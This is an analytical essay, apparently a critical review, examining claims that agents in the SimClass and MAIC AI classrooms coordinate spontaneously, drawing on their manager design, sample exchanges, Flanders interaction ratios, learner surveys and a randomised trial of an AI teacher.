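| Language-model selector | One model that reads the whole conversation | The selector's instructions and training, the role descriptions, and what the agents have said |
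| Bidding | The agents bid and the program compares | The agents' prompts and training, and their reactions to the conversation |
| Self-selection | Each agent for itself | The agents' prompts and training, and their reactions to the conversation |

SimClass belongs in the fourth row. Chaganti, in *Group chat workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*, recommends a moderated group chat for tasks in which agents "should react to each other's outputs, not just the original input". A moderator makes this possible by showing the next speaker one message, but whether the reply uses that message depends on the model that writes it.

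### Is good designation spontaneous?

SimClass's designers told the manager to pick speakers and gave it a list of functions to pick from, so it designates speakers because it was scripted to. The June 2024 version of the SimClass paper nevertheless described the manager as spontaneously capable of designating appropriate speakers. Why it picks the assistant in one state and a classmate in another is still an open question.

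The manager's prompt could help explain why the manager chooses the teacher after a classmate's question, but Zhang and colleagues don't print it, although they print the prompts for the teacher, the assistant and the four classmates. If the prompt only asked for the most suitable participant, the choice would come from the model's general knowledge of how lessons go, with help from the role descriptions. If it told the manager to return to the teacher after any classmate has spoken, the manager would simply be following that instruction.

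AutoGen's default selection prompt is an example of a general instruction. It presents the task as a role-play game, lists the available roles, and instructs the model to read the conversation and return the name of the next role. It doesn't mention teachers, questions or order in class. If the SimClass manager had a prompt of this kind, its designers could fairly say that they had not written the particular sequences. Zhang and colleagues say that they followed AutoGen, but they may not have copied its prompt, and a manager that must choose functions as well as speakers needs further instructions.

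Descriptions of the later platforms do not resolve this question. Yu and colleagues describe MAIC's manager with the same kind of mapping, from a class state to an agent and an action. MAIC presents its public repository as the core implementation of the platform's algorithms, but the repository's introductory page does not include the manager's wording.

OpenMAIC's documentation gives more detail about the mechanism. According to AMD, the director agent, OpenMAIC's counterpart of the manager, runs at every turn. In the version THU-MAIC described in June 2026, the director was a graph built with LangGraph, a library for defining the steps of an agent system and the permitted moves between them. THU-MAIC describes the director loop of late November as calling on agents through a function named call_agent. These descriptions explain how an agent receives a turn but contain no instruction about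 which agent should receive it, or when.

The same documentation lists agents that "proactively initiate discussions" as a feature. If the director assigns every turn, an agent can initiate a discussion only after the director has called on it, so the director at least shares the initiative. The learner, however, can join in at any time and can also be called on, which partly restores the first human rule. Even a full copy of the director's instructions from 2026 would be weak evidence about the manager of 2024, because so much of the software has changed.

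Yu and colleagues took 500 decisions that the system had made in the two Tsinghua courses and asked expert teachers and teaching assistants what should have happened next in each situation. The manager's choices matched the experts' less often when descriptions of the agents' roles were removed from its input. Without the descriptions, it could still sometimes find the right agent from how the agents had behaved earlier in the chat.

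This is the most useful result available on the question, but it is mixed. Much of the manager's skill depends on text that the designers wrote. When a learner asks for an explanation and one agent's description mentions providing supplementary information, the manager can choose that agent by matching the request to the description. Language models do this well, but it is hardly spontaneous in the sense that matters for group behaviour. The skill that remains without the descriptions is more interesting, because the manager then infers from the conversation who usually does what. However, the agents behaved in those ways because of their own role prompts, so the manager may be recovering the designers' instructions indirectly.

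Yu and colleagues mention that they collected a large amount of interaction data and adapted several models for classroom management, either by further training or by tuning prompts. A manager trained on recorded lessons could learn to return to the teacher even if no prompt mentions it. That behavior would count as "programmed in advance" on the strict reading, which includes training.

*Spontaneous* might still reasonably describe strategies that a controller discovers in training. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) introduces a controller, unrelated to Microsoft's tool, that is itself a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The controller splits a problem into subtasks, assigns each one to a worker agent and determines which workers can see one another's output. Its designers did not write its strategies,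 such as having one step refine the result of another. But a single model developed these strategies because it was trained on a reward, and the workers did not have to work anything out among themselves. Zhang and colleagues report no comparable training for the SimClass manager, so even this kind of emergence does not support their claim.

It is also unclear how well these systems chose speakers. In their November 2024 revision, Zhang and colleagues write that the controller "seamlessly designates appropriate speakers". Two months earlier, Yu and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, had called the manager's results "below optimal levels". The two systems were closely related and taught the same courses. The more critical statement deserves more weight because it rests on 500 decisions, while the other accompanies a few sample exchanges. Agreement with experts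 is still an imperfect measure. Yu and colleagues call the evaluation of these decisions highly subjective, and two good teachers might easily disagree about whether a classmate should speak before the lesson goes on.

Yu and colleagues also noticed that the agents partly make up for the manager's mistakes. If the manager picks the teacher when the assistant would have been better, the teacher agent can usually still answer the question, because the underlying model can deal with requests outside its assigned role. They add that the choice of agent still matters. For example, the teacher agent has a softer tone and may handle messages that raise safety concerns less well than the assistant.

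A smooth transcript is therefore poor evidence that the manager chose speakers well. A capable model in almost any role will say something sensible about the last message, so the lesson can flow even when the manager has chosen badly. Judging the choices requires comparing them with the available alternatives, as the experts did. The revision rightly drops *spontaneously* from its sentence about the manager, and *seamlessly* is not much better supported.

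### Imposed order and negotiated order

Suppose that the teacher speaks next after nine out of ten classmate questions. If a central selector chooses each speaker, this pattern requires only that one model, which reads the whole conversation, usually picks the teacher. The assistant and the other classmates cannot speak unless selected, so the transcript would be the same even if none of them tended to hold back.

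The same pattern would require more of agents that choose for themselves when to speak. The teacher agent would have to take up the question, and the others would have to leave it alone or respond more slowly. If the assistant began answering such questions first, the teacher would have to adjust or the class would get two answers. The order of speakers would depend on how the agents respond to one another, which is what people usually mean when they say a group has worked something out.

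If a centrally managed class loses its assistant, the manager can give the assistant's turns to the teacher, and no other agent has to change its behaviour. In a self-selecting class, the assistant's work gets done only if another agent identifies an unanswered question and responds to it. Both classes may recover equally well, but in the managed class a single model is responsible for the recovery.

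Agents that choose when to speak do not necessarily coordinate. Five agents might each read the learner's message, ignore one another and bid according to how well the topic suits their roles. The highest bidder would speak, and the order would look sensible even though the agents had not coordinated. Agents can also coordinate when a manager chooses the speaker. In the interaction turns, the manager leaves the wording to the speakers, so the teacher agent can still build on a classmate's remark or ignore it. However, a manager that responds to the learner's message can make two agents' turns vary together even if neither agent affects the other, which makes their coordination harder to measure.

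A defender of the original claim could object that the manager is also a language model in the system and should count as part of the group. This objection has some merit, because the visible agents' messages enter the class state, which influences the manager's choice of who speaks next. Habits that nobody wrote could develop in this loop. The manager might call on the Inquisitive Mind more and more often because its questions led to lively discussions earlier in the lesson, and the class might turn into a question-and-answer session that no prompt specified. That pattern would be a fair candidate for emergence because interaction would have produced it.

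SimClass became known for the published claim that its classmates and teachers support one another. Coordination through the manager's loop would be a different achievement, because the visible agents need only produce messages for the manager to sort. Replacing the manager with a rotation that doesn't depend on the conversation would break the loop while still letting each agent read what the others have said.

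## How distracted and discouraged learners are handled

The manager agent chooses which agent answers a learner's message, and that agent writes the answer under its own role prompt. Zhang and colleagues publish four exchanges as evidence of group behaviour, one for each category of classroom behaviour. Only one contains a disruption, meaning a message from the learner that pulls the class away from the lesson. Another shows a discouraged learner, and the other two show ordinary teaching. The June 2024 version labels every classmate "Classmate", so readers could not compare an agent's behaviour with its instructions. The November revision names the speakers and includes their role prompts.

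### Role descriptions and role prompts

The paper describes each agent twice, in a role description for readers in the main text and in a role prompt in the appendix, and the two sometimes differ.

The agents' descriptions and their published prompts differ most on keeping order. The Class Clown's description includes helping to guide the class when the learner is distracted, but its prompt only tells it to offer humorous, insightful or divergent opinions on the course material and to avoid off-topic remarks. The assistant's description includes maintaining discipline, which the June version calls the assistant's primary role. The assistant's prompt doesn't mention discipline, and its main role there is to provide supplementary information without interrupting the lesson unnecessarily.

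The Inquisitive Mind's description gives it no part in classroom management, but its prompt rules out questions unrelated to the lesson and requires everything it writes to benefit the students' learning. These are fairly strong instructions to stay on the subject, whatever the learner has just written. The teacher's prompt has a similar effect, because when learners don't ask questions, the teacher should encourage them and continue the lesson.

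A duty that appears only in the description cannot directly influence the model that plays the part, but it might have an effect through the manager if the manager reads the descriptions, as MAIC's does. The published prompts are also incomplete templates. They omit the classmates' format instructions, for example, so a line about distracted learners may exist in a part that Zhang and colleagues left out.

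| Learner's situation | What happened | What the role or prompt already called for | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to eat steak | The Inquisitive Mind talks about chef robots and returns to the topic; the teacher takes up the robot idea | Inquisitive Mind: everything must benefit learning. Teacher: encourage and continue | Why an agent without management duties spoke first; why the teacher's reply resembles the classmate's |
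| Feels useless | The assistant offers comfort, then the Class Clown does | Both: emotional companionship. Assistant: an encouraging tone. Class Clown: relevance to the course | Why the Class Clown followed; whether it reacted to the assistant or only to the learner |
| Asks about backpropagation | The teacher explains, then the Note Taker shares notes | Teacher: clear answers. Note Taker: short, friendly summaries | Why the notes came at that moment |
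| Listens to the teacher on Alan Turing | The Deep Thinker raises a doubt | Counterexamples and questions about the material | Why the Deep Thinker got the turn |

### The learner who wanted steak

A learner disrupts the course on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by writing, "I want to eat steak." The Inquisitive Mind connects this to AI by describing a chef robot that could cook a steak to suit the learner's taste and health, then returns to AGI. The teacher agrees and imagines a smart kitchen in which an AI system adapts the cooking to the learner's preferences.

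The Inquisitive Mind's reply follows easily from its prompt. The character should be lively and full of wonder, and whatever it writes must help students learn, so in a course on AI it answers a wish for steak with a remark about AI and steak. One agent could do this without any others present. The reply departs from the role only in that its published part contains no questions, although the Inquisitive Mind specialises in them.

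The choice of speaker is harder to explain. The manager picked the Inquisitive Mind, which had no classroom management duties. Based on the role descriptions, the Class Clown or the assistant would have been the expected choice, so the Inquisitive Mind was not simply carrying out its assigned duty. But the manager may have chosen badly, and the Inquisitive Mind may have coped anyway, as agents on the later platform often did.

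The teacher's turn is the best candidate for emergent coordination. It opens by agreeing, and its AI kitchen closely resembles the classmate's chef robot. The teacher agent probably took the idea from the classmate, although a model that has to get from steak back to AI might produce a smart kitchen without that cue. If the idea did come from the classmate, then the classmate turned the learner's remark into something the class could discuss and the teacher gave it official approval, a division of labour that no published prompt describes.

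The teacher's reply is a strange way to keep order, because the Inquisitive Mind had already gone back to AGI and the teacher then returned to the kitchen. A smart kitchen is at least an application of AI, and the teacher may have moved on afterwards, since the published reply breaks off. Still, this reply prolongs the tangent, and it is the best evidence of coordination in the exchange.

A division of labour would also have to appear in more than one exchange. In the flying racecar example from the later platform, a classmate again spoke first and the teacher second, but the teacher ended the tangent instead of extending it. The two exchanges share little beyond the order of speakers, and in both systems a manager chose that order.

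### The learner who felt useless

In the second exchange, a learner writes that they know nothing and are useless. The assistant urges them not to say that, because learning is gradual, everyone has their own pace, and the important thing is to keep trying. The Class Clown also reassures them by comparing them with smart home assistants, saying that these too knew little at first and improved by continuing to learn.

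Both agents' duties include emotional companionship, and the assistant's prompt calls for a friendly and encouraging tone. The Class Clown's prompt doesn't mention comfort, but it requires every contribution to be relevant to the course, which may be why the encouragement comes with an analogy from AI. The kindness is unsurprising because a chatbot trained to be helpful will usually respond kindly to someone who criticizes themselves, whatever character it is playing.

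Zhang and colleagues stress that the classmate steps in after the assistant and uses earlier class content, but the manager settled the order, and every agent could read that content in the shared history. Apart from the analogy, the Class Clown largely repeats the assistant. Both tell the learner to stop thinking or talking like that and explain that learning takes time. Two agents that ignored each other and answered only the learner could easily have written these replies. A classmate building on the assistant's answer might have asked what the learner found difficult, but neither agent asks this in the published text.

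### Two ordinary teaching exchanges

The other two exchanges follow the prompts closely. In one, the teacher mentions "exploding gradients", and the learner asks whether anything really explodes. The teacher explains that the name refers to numerical trouble during backpropagation. When the learner asks what backpropagation is, the teacher describes it as the process that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The Note Taker then thanks the teacher and shares notes.

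The Note Taker is clearly reacting to the teacher here, because its notes summarise what the teacher has just explained. But its prompt requires it to do this, so the exchange is a poor example of emergence, though it does show coordination well.

In the other, the teacher says that Turing's idea of a thinking machine anticipated many features of modern intelligent systems. The Deep Thinker wonders what Turing would make of phone voice assistants, and suggests he might insist that true intelligence is more than mimicking people. The prompt calls for this kind of challenge, but the suggestion is historically doubtful, since Turing's best-known proposal was to judge a machine by how well it imitates a person in conversation. A correction from the teacher agent would have been better evidence of interaction than the remark itself, but the published exchange ends there.

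### Does the group keep better order than the teacher?

To support the claim that the agents together keep order better than the teacher would alone, Zhang and colleagues would need to count disruptions, define successful handling, and compare the success rate with that of a teacher-only class. The paper reports no such count, success rate or comparison.

Their experiments couldn't have provided the comparison either. They invited 48 students for the first round, eight for each combination of course and classroom version. One version had no classmates but kept the assistant, whose description includes maintaining discipline. In the lecture-only version, the learner couldn't write, so nobody could disrupt the class. They never tested a class in which a learner could be disruptive and only the teacher could respond.

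They also excluded participants who got half or fewer of the final quiz questions right, which left 38 students. This is a sensible way to check that paid participants followed the course, but it probably removes some of the most distracted learners from the analysis.

The learner who wanted steak may not have been distracted, but bored or curious to see what the system would do. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a comparison of two educational chatbots, counts testing or mocking the system as off-task, along with off-task talk and asking the chatbot to do the student's work. A playful learner might enjoy the chef robot and try to get another.

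The teacher agent has no instruction to tell anyone off, and on its own it would presumably say something encouraging and continue. A classmate's gentle reply is therefore probably not what lets a learner rejoin the lesson without a telling-off, though it plausibly could be among people. The published exchange also stops before the learner writes again, so it doesn't show whether the learner returned to the lesson.

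*Thinking Is Not Writing* classified 641 messages from 62 students and compared two chatbots. With one of them, 8% of messages were off-task. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined school students' conversations with an AI that followed their teachers' prompts. Off-topic exchanges occurred in 13.1% of conversations, but fewer than 1% counted as off track. A conversation can evidently contain a tangent and still serve its purpose, so a count of tangents is a poor measure of order unless it also includes how often learners return to the subject. The low off-track rate also suggests that a well-instructed AI can keep most students on the subject without simulated classmates.

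A similar count could be made on MAIC, where Hao and colleagues classified the messages of 110 students who had completed the AI course. In a group of 63 students who mostly asked questions, an average of 8% of messages were unrelated to the course content. In another group of 33, the average was 52%. Not all of these were disruptions, because the category includes messages about the progress of the lesson as well as tangents such as asking the teacher for lunch recommendations. The second group also used 9% of its messages to manage the AI classmates.

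The logs record who spoke, when and on which slide, so researchers could find out which agent answered each tangent and whether the learner's next message returned to the lesson. They would also need to check whether tangents do any harm. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in final exam scores between the groups after allowing for prior knowledge.

### Learners who write nothing

All of this concerns learners who write something, but human tutors often face students who stay silent. *TutorUp* (Pan, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed volunteers who teach mathematics online to children in Mexico and found that keeping students engaged was their greatest challenge. The tutors described students who miss class, don't respond to questions or messages, never ask anything, or know an answer but keep it to themselves. Some students lacked confidence and were afraid of making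 mistakes.

These students would send no message for the Inquisitive Mind to turn into a remark about robots, so SimClass would just carry on with the lesson. Silence is not always a bad sign. Fourteen of the students that Hao and colleagues studied sent no messages and still finished the course, with exam results similar to the others'. But the study covered only the 110 of 312 enrolled students who finished, so it probably missed many of the most discouraged learners.

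*Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* studies one semester of the MAIC course, in which 76 of 186 students didn't finish and 34 of those never completed a chapter. Students who got further tended to write more often and at greater length. To reach students at risk of dropping out, the researchers used an agent outside the classroom that wrote them personal emails based on their earlier conversations.

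The researchers emailed at-risk students in the middle of the next semester. Logins rose from 14 in the three days before the emails to 25 in the three days after. Seventeen students logged in during the second period, and eight of them had received an email after an average absence of almost 53 days. The researchers credit the emails for the increase, which is plausible after such long absences, but they had no comparison group of at-risk students who weren't emailed. A classmate agent could not have helped these eight students because they were not in the classroom.

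### Simulators built around disruption

Some classroom simulators train teachers to handle disruption, so the agents misbehave and a human has to restore order. *A Proof-of-Concept of an Integrated VR and AI Application* (Docter, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality classroom built at Delft University of Technology, where a trainee teacher faces virtual pupils who may chat instead of working.

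Each pupil has a mood score from 1 to 10. When the trainee speaks to a pupil, a language model judges whether the effect is positive, neutral or negative. The program then changes the score by up to three points, depending on the trainee's words, distance and gaze. The language model also writes the pupil's reply. Every 30 seconds each pupil's mood gets a little worse, and a bad mood spreads to another pupil, more likely one sitting nearby.

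Restlessness in the Delft simulator spreads from desk to desk by a scripted rule, though a trainee might take it for spontaneous group behaviour. Docter and colleagues explain the rule and compare it to the spread of a disease. The mood scores also measure a trainee's success, since calming the class changes them. SimClass has no comparable measure of a learner's distraction. It is not yet known whether trainees learn anything from the Delft simulator, because the designers played the trainee themselves in this first round of development.

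Aquilina (2026), in *An Intelligent Virtual Teaching Environment with Emotional Recognition*, leaves more to language models. The teacher chooses bullying, talking during the lesson or damage to property, and a model writes the scene and gives each pupil starting values for ten emotions. When the teacher speaks to a pupil, another model call identifies the emotion in the message and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The program then updates each of the pupil's emotions:

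new value = old value + intensity × multiplier

The multiplier depends on both the emotion in the message and the pupil's emotion that it changes. For anger and happiness it is −0.5, so an angry message with an intensity of 0.8 lowers the pupil's happiness by 0.4.

Written rules also largely determine who answers. A pupil must respond when the teacher speaks to that pupil alone, and all pupils stay silent when the teacher has selected nobody. If the teacher speaks to several at once, a model decides for each pupil whether to respond. Each decision is based on the pupil's own details and emotions and the teacher's message, not on the other pupils' choices, so if only one pupil answers, that isn't because the others coordinated to let that pupil speak. Aquilina describes the mechanism in enough detail to establish this without running the system, but the manager's prompt is unpublished, so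 the steak exchange can't be checked in the same way.

These projects also evaluate the training more directly. Pan and colleagues had 16 novice tutors use both their simulator and a version without simulated students. They rated the simulator higher, and an evaluation of their conversations suggested that it helped them learn and apply strategies for engaging students. In *Training Classroom Management Skills with VR*, Heinemann, Hartanto and Schroeder turn data recorded during virtual disturbances into charts that help trainees reflect on their performance.

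Simulated pupils could also disrupt lessons to test SimClass, but they may be too easy to manage. An early version of Bob, one of the Delft pupils, thanked the teacher so elaborately for a kind remark that Docter and colleagues had to add examples of how adolescents talk. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students found them uniformly articulate and emotionally unresponsive. A bored human might not return to the lesson after a remark about chef robots, even if a simulated student did.

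## What the classroom measurements show

Printed exchanges cover only a few turns of a lesson, so Zhang and colleagues described whole lessons by labelling what the participants did, surveying the learners, and comparing the full classroom with versions that had fewer participants. Later studies at Tsinghua added exam scores and a randomised trial. Most of these measurements concern learning and participation, so they are relevant to emergence only where they show that some participants changed what others did.

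### The two SimClass experiments

In the June 2024 experiment, run with GPT-4, each of the 48 students took either the AI course, which had 50 slides, or the study-skills course, which had 45. Each course had three versions: the full classroom, a classroom without classmates, and a lecture without interaction. Excluding students with low quiz scores left 38, with at least five in every combination of course and version.

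In groups this small, one talkative student can shift an average. The exclusions may also have distorted the comparison, because a version that taught badly would have lost more of its weakest students and looked better than it was.

The November revision added a larger online experiment in which GLM-4 ran the agents. Zhang and colleagues recruited over 400 students, of whom 118 finished. This larger sample is useful for describing the full classroom. But they still used the 48-student experiment to compare versions of the classroom, so every claim about what the classmates add depends on the smaller sample.

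Fewer than 30% of the recruits finished. In *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, MAIC students who got further tended to write more. If the same was true of these recruits, an average taken from finishers overstates how active an ordinary learner would be.

### How the Flanders system describes a lesson

Zhang and colleagues analysed the lessons with the Flanders Interaction Analysis System, which education researchers have used since the 1960s to describe talk in classrooms. It has nine categories of talk:

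| Speaker | Type of talk | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Indirect influence | 1. accepts feelings; 2. praises or encourages; 3. accepts ideas; 4. asks questions |
| Teacher | Direct influence | 5. lectures; 6. gives directions; 7. criticises |
| Student | Response | 8. responds to the teacher |
| Student | Initiation | 9. starts something, such as a question or a new idea |

A tenth category covers silence and confusion. The following invented lesson has ten turns:

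| Turn | What happens | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher explains what a neural network is | 5 |
| 2 | The teacher describes one that recognises faces | 5 |
| 3 | The teacher asks for another use | 4 |
| 4 | The learner suggests translation | 8 |
| 5 | The teacher praises the suggestion | 2 |
| 6 | The teacher explains how networks learn | 5 |
| 7 | The Inquisitive Mind asks whether they ever forget | 9 |
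| 8 | The teacher explains that they can | 5 |
| 9 | The Note Taker shares a summary | 9 |
| 10 | The teacher begins the next slide | 5 |

Four ratios summarise such a sequence:

- Teacher talk is the share of turns in categories 1 to 7, here 7/10 = 0.7.
- Student talk is the share in categories 8 and 9, here 3/10 = 0.3.
- The indirect-to-direct ratio divides the turns in categories 1 to 4 by those in categories 5 to 7, here 2/5 = 0.4.
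- The student initiation ratio divides the turns in category 9 by all student turns, here 2/3, or about 0.67.

The learner in this lesson only answered a question. The initiation ratio was still 0.67 because both initiatives came from classmate agents, which the system counts as students. Without their two turns, the ratio would be zero.

The system also records which category follows which in a matrix. The row gives the category of the first turn in each pair, and the column gives the category of the second. In the invented lesson, row 5, column 9 contains a 2 because a student initiative followed lecturing twice. Row 9, column 5 also contains a 2 because the teacher lectured after each initiative.

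Zhang and colleagues added up the matrices of all the students in each version. They found that teachers mostly lectured, while students mostly asked questions or responded to the lecture and sometimes talked to one another. Removing the classmates made the patterns less varied. Because the manager chooses the speakers, these patterns are weak evidence of coordination.

### Similar totals, different lessons

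In the June version, Zhang and colleagues concluded that SimClass "effectively simulates traditional classrooms". Teacher talk supports this conclusion best. It made up 0.824 of the AI course, within the range of 0.771 to 0.826 that they cite for traditional classrooms. The revision compares the online lessons with those of expert human teachers, and the other ratios turn out very differently:

| AI course, November revision | SimClass | Expert human teachers |
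|---|---|---|
| Teacher talk | 0.816 | 0.771 |
| Indirect-to-direct ratio | 0.058 | 1.473 |
| Student initiation ratio | 0.896 | 0.121 |
| *Calculated from these ratios, as shares of all talk:* | | |
| Teacher, indirect | 4.5% | 45.9% |
| Teacher, direct | 77.1% | 31.2% |
| Students responding | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| Students initiating | 16.5% | 2.8% |

(The calculated shares assume that all talk belongs to either teachers or students.)

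Teachers and students share the talk in similar proportions in SimClass and in lessons taught by expert humans, but what they say differs greatly. Expert human teachers spend almost half of the talk on questions, praise, and students' feelings and ideas, and their students mostly respond. In SimClass, teachers mostly lecture and students raise points unprompted.

The teacher agent lectures so much partly because it delivers a prepared script, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The script also affects the indirect-to-direct ratio. In the June experiment, the lecture-only version of the study-skills course had a ratio of 0.089, although nobody was there to answer or encourage, compared with 0.127 for the full version. Much of the apparent responsiveness in that course could therefore have come from questions and encouragement in the script.

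Even the agreement on teacher talk is less exact than it looks. In Flanders's original procedure, an observer records a category every three seconds, so a long explanation counts many times. Zhang and colleagues instead labelled interactions in a text chat. The teacher agent's messages in the AI course averaged 353 words and the learner's about 19, so a measure based on time or words would give the teacher a much larger share of the talk.

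### Who takes the initiative?

The student initiation ratio for the AI course was 0.493 in the June version and 0.896 in the revision. The model, the students and the treatment of silence all changed between the two versions, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

The treatment of silence is the least likely explanation. Teacher and student talk in the June version add up to 0.986, which leaves 0.014 for silence and confusion. Even if all of that had counted as student initiation, the ratio would have risen only to about 0.53. The change of model may matter more, because GLM-4 could have written livelier classmates or, as manager, called on them more often. Students who finished an online course voluntarily may also have asked more questions than the paid participants in June.

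The ratio also combines human learners with classmate agents. Some of these agents, such as the Inquisitive Mind, are instructed to ask questions, and those questions count as student initiative. In the June version of the study-skills course, the ratio was 0.233 when the learner was the only student and 0.597 with classmate agents. The learners may have spoken up more with classmates present, but the agents' own questions could account for the whole increase.

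Human learners probably contribute to the high ratio too. Hao and colleagues coded the messages of human learners in MAIC's AI course, using a scheme based partly on the Flanders categories. Replies to questions averaged only 1% of messages in the group that mostly asked questions, and 7% in another group that put more effort into managing the class. Human learners in these classrooms evidently start most of their own exchanges. Separate counts for humans and agents would show how much each contributed to the ratio in SimClass.

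GPT-4 assigned the labels. To check them, Zhang and colleagues had an expert in the Flanders system label a sample of 100 items, and the expert agreed with GPT-4 on 92. They report that the expert also found the other eight hard to classify. The agreement is good overall but less reassuring for the initiation ratio. If the sample resembled the June version of the AI course, about 73 items would have been direct teacher talk, most of it easily recognised lecturing, and only about 16 would have been student talk. A few errors between "responds" and "initiates" among those 16 could change the ratio considerably, and the overall agreement rate does not show where the errors fell.

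Hao and colleagues checked their coding more thoroughly. Three education researchers first tested the scheme on 200 dialogue entries, and the team then refined the prompts for two language models until the models agreed well with human coders. Two people reviewed the models' labels for the full dataset while a third coded it independently, and the reliability was 0.97. Another advantage is that their figures cover only human messages.

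### What learners reported

Zhang and colleagues based their survey on the Community of Inquiry, a framework for studying online learning that distinguishes three kinds of presence. *Cognitive presence* is how far learners can work out and confirm meaning through reflection and discussion. *Teaching presence* is how well the class is designed and directed towards its goals. *Social presence* is how far participants can come across as real people with feelings. Learners answered one question about each, on a scale from 0 to 2.

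In the June experiment, all three ratings were lowest in the lecture-only version. Cognitive and social presence were higher with classmates than without, while teaching presence was good in every version. The full classroom did better in the study-skills course than in the AI course, perhaps because students have more to learn from one another about university life than about neural networks.

The low social rating of the lecture was almost guaranteed. Learners had instructions to give 0 points if there was no interaction with students or the platform failed to attract any, and interaction was switched off in the lecture-only version. The question about cognitive presence also asked learners to rate the platform's "responses", which a lecture doesn't provide. The comparison between the classes with and without classmates is fairer, since learners could interact in both, but it still rests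 on single questions and very small groups.

On MAIC, Yu and colleagues used a longer questionnaire based on the same framework, with ratings out of 5. Students gave the AI teacher an average of 4.12 for communicating the course's goals and 4.03 for encouraging them to explore new concepts, but only 3.51 for feedback on their strengths and weaknesses. Yu and colleagues suggest that the AI teacher adapted too little to individual students because everyone heard the same script.

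The interviews were also mixed. One student was amazed when the AI answered a question with a follow-up question, while another called the teaching "quite mechanical". *AI as Learning Partners*, a 2025 study of students' perceptions by the Tsinghua group, apparently found a similar gap. According to AMD, it highlights emotional resonance as an area for the next generation of these classrooms to improve. The same research group therefore still sees work to do on emotional connection, although the SimClass paper claimed that comforting a discouraged learner was one of the group behaviours.

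These opinions say little about coordination. A learner could enjoy a class whose agents ignored one another, as long as each wrote something interesting.

### Participation and test scores

In the revision, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.33 between learners' activity in class and their quiz scores. Statistically, activity accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. Activity may not have caused any of this variation, because students who already know more or care more about the subject may both write more and score higher.

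Yu and colleagues found similar correlations on MAIC and went a step further by controlling for students' scores in the first module:

| | Number of messages | Length of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 0.341 | 0.202 |
| Final exam | 0.346 | 0.333 |
| Average quiz score, with control | 0.206 | 0.177 |
| Final exam, with control | 0.174 (not significant) | 0.235 |

(They used logarithms of the number and length of messages, so that a few very talkative students would not dominate.)

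All four associations weakened with the control, and the one between the number of messages and the final exam was no longer statistically significant. Differences that already existed early in the course therefore probably explain part of the original correlations. The control may miss differences in motivation, but it may also hide a real benefit, since students could already have learned something from chatting during the first module.

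The silent students on MAIC had exam results similar to everyone else's, which makes a causal interpretation even harder to support. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the students who mostly asked questions sent an average of 31 messages, about two-thirds of them questions. The other group that wrote messages averaged 27, about a quarter of them questions.

Fourteen silent students are too few to show that silence does no harm, and the comparison of exam scores seems to have left out some of the students who finished. But the result is a reason to be cautious about using the amount of chat to measure learning. Hao and colleagues suggest that silent students may have learned by watching the classmate agents talk. That would be an effect of the group, but they did not measure it.

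These studies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Hao and colleagues started with 312 enrolled students and the dropout study started with 186, but both report 110 students finishing the same course, so they may well describe the same people. The 2026 journal version of the MAIC report by Yu and colleagues gives the same broad totals as the 2024 version.

According to AMD, the journal version reports results from a two-month run of the AI course that 319 students completed, 86.3% of whom interacted with the agents. AMD also says that "nearly 80% of class time" went to asking questions or starting new ideas. That is implausible for a course built around lectures, and the figure is more likely a share of the students' messages.

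### A randomised trial of the AI teacher

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence on learning in *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, because they randomly assigned students to different kinds of teaching. They recruited 140 undergraduates in Beijing. One group attended a live lecture by a human teacher. Another watched recorded videos and could open a separate chatbot. The third learned from an AI teacher on MAIC and could pause it or interrupt it with questions.

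Qin and colleagues kept the rest of the teaching as similar as possible. All three groups covered the same two modules of the AI course with the same slides and scripts. The AI teacher spoke in a synthetic copy of the human teacher's voice and had the same name, "Teacher L." The researchers removed 15 students who had given nearly identical answers throughout the questionnaires and analysed the remaining 125.

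Students with the AI teacher felt more in control of their learning, scoring 0.73 points higher on the trial's measure of control than the human-taught students and 0.42 points higher than the video group. Part of the difference from the human-taught students was built into the design, since students were asked whether they could set their own pace and allocate their own time, which is difficult in a live lecture. The three groups did not differ significantly in cognitive, emotional or behavioural engagement.

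On the test immediately afterwards, the AI group answered 12.8 percentage points more questions correctly than the human-taught group, or about two more out of 16. The trial reports the video group's results inconsistently. In the text, the AI group scored 11.2 points higher than the video group, but in the results table, 11.2 points is the video group's lead over the human-taught group. If the table is correct, the AI group outscored the video group by only 1.6 points, about a quarter of one question. The table is more consistent with the discussion, in which Qin and colleagues claim an advantage over the video group only for perceived control. If the table is right, most of the AI group's gain over the human-taught group may have come from studying at their own pace.

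Qin and colleagues also found that students who felt more in control scored higher, even after allowing for age, gender, prior knowledge and study habits. But their statistical model left out the kind of teaching each student received. Feeling in control was most common in the AI group, so it might predict scores partly because that group did well for other reasons.

The trial tested a single AI teacher that lectured and answered questions, without a class of other agents. If that teacher did as well as the results suggest, one agent may be enough to produce good test scores on MAIC, so those scores don't show that the agents worked together.

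### What changed without the classmates

Only the 48-student experiment compared classes with and without classmates. The following figures are the average number of words per message:

| Participant | AI course, with classmates | AI course, without | Study-skills course, with classmates | Study-skills course, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 18.9 | 13.9 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Assistant | 82.3 | 71.1 | 90.6 | 68.2 |
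| Teacher | 353.0 | 358.2 | 218.3 | 212.3 |
| Classmates | 123.0 | – | 147.7 | – |

Learners wrote shorter messages in both courses when they had no classmates. The revision reports decreases of 26.5% and 45.2%, but the second is 47.1% when calculated from the lengths in the table. The revision repeats the June lengths, so it does not provide a second test of the effect.

The most natural reading is that classmates affect learners. The difference is large and in the same direction in both courses, and the survey ratings are consistent with this reading. The evidence would be more convincing with a measure of how much individual students varied, because a couple of keen writers could produce such a gap in groups of five to eight. Longer messages are also not necessarily better. Learners may have adapted to classmates who wrote more than 100 words at a time, or had more to respond to.

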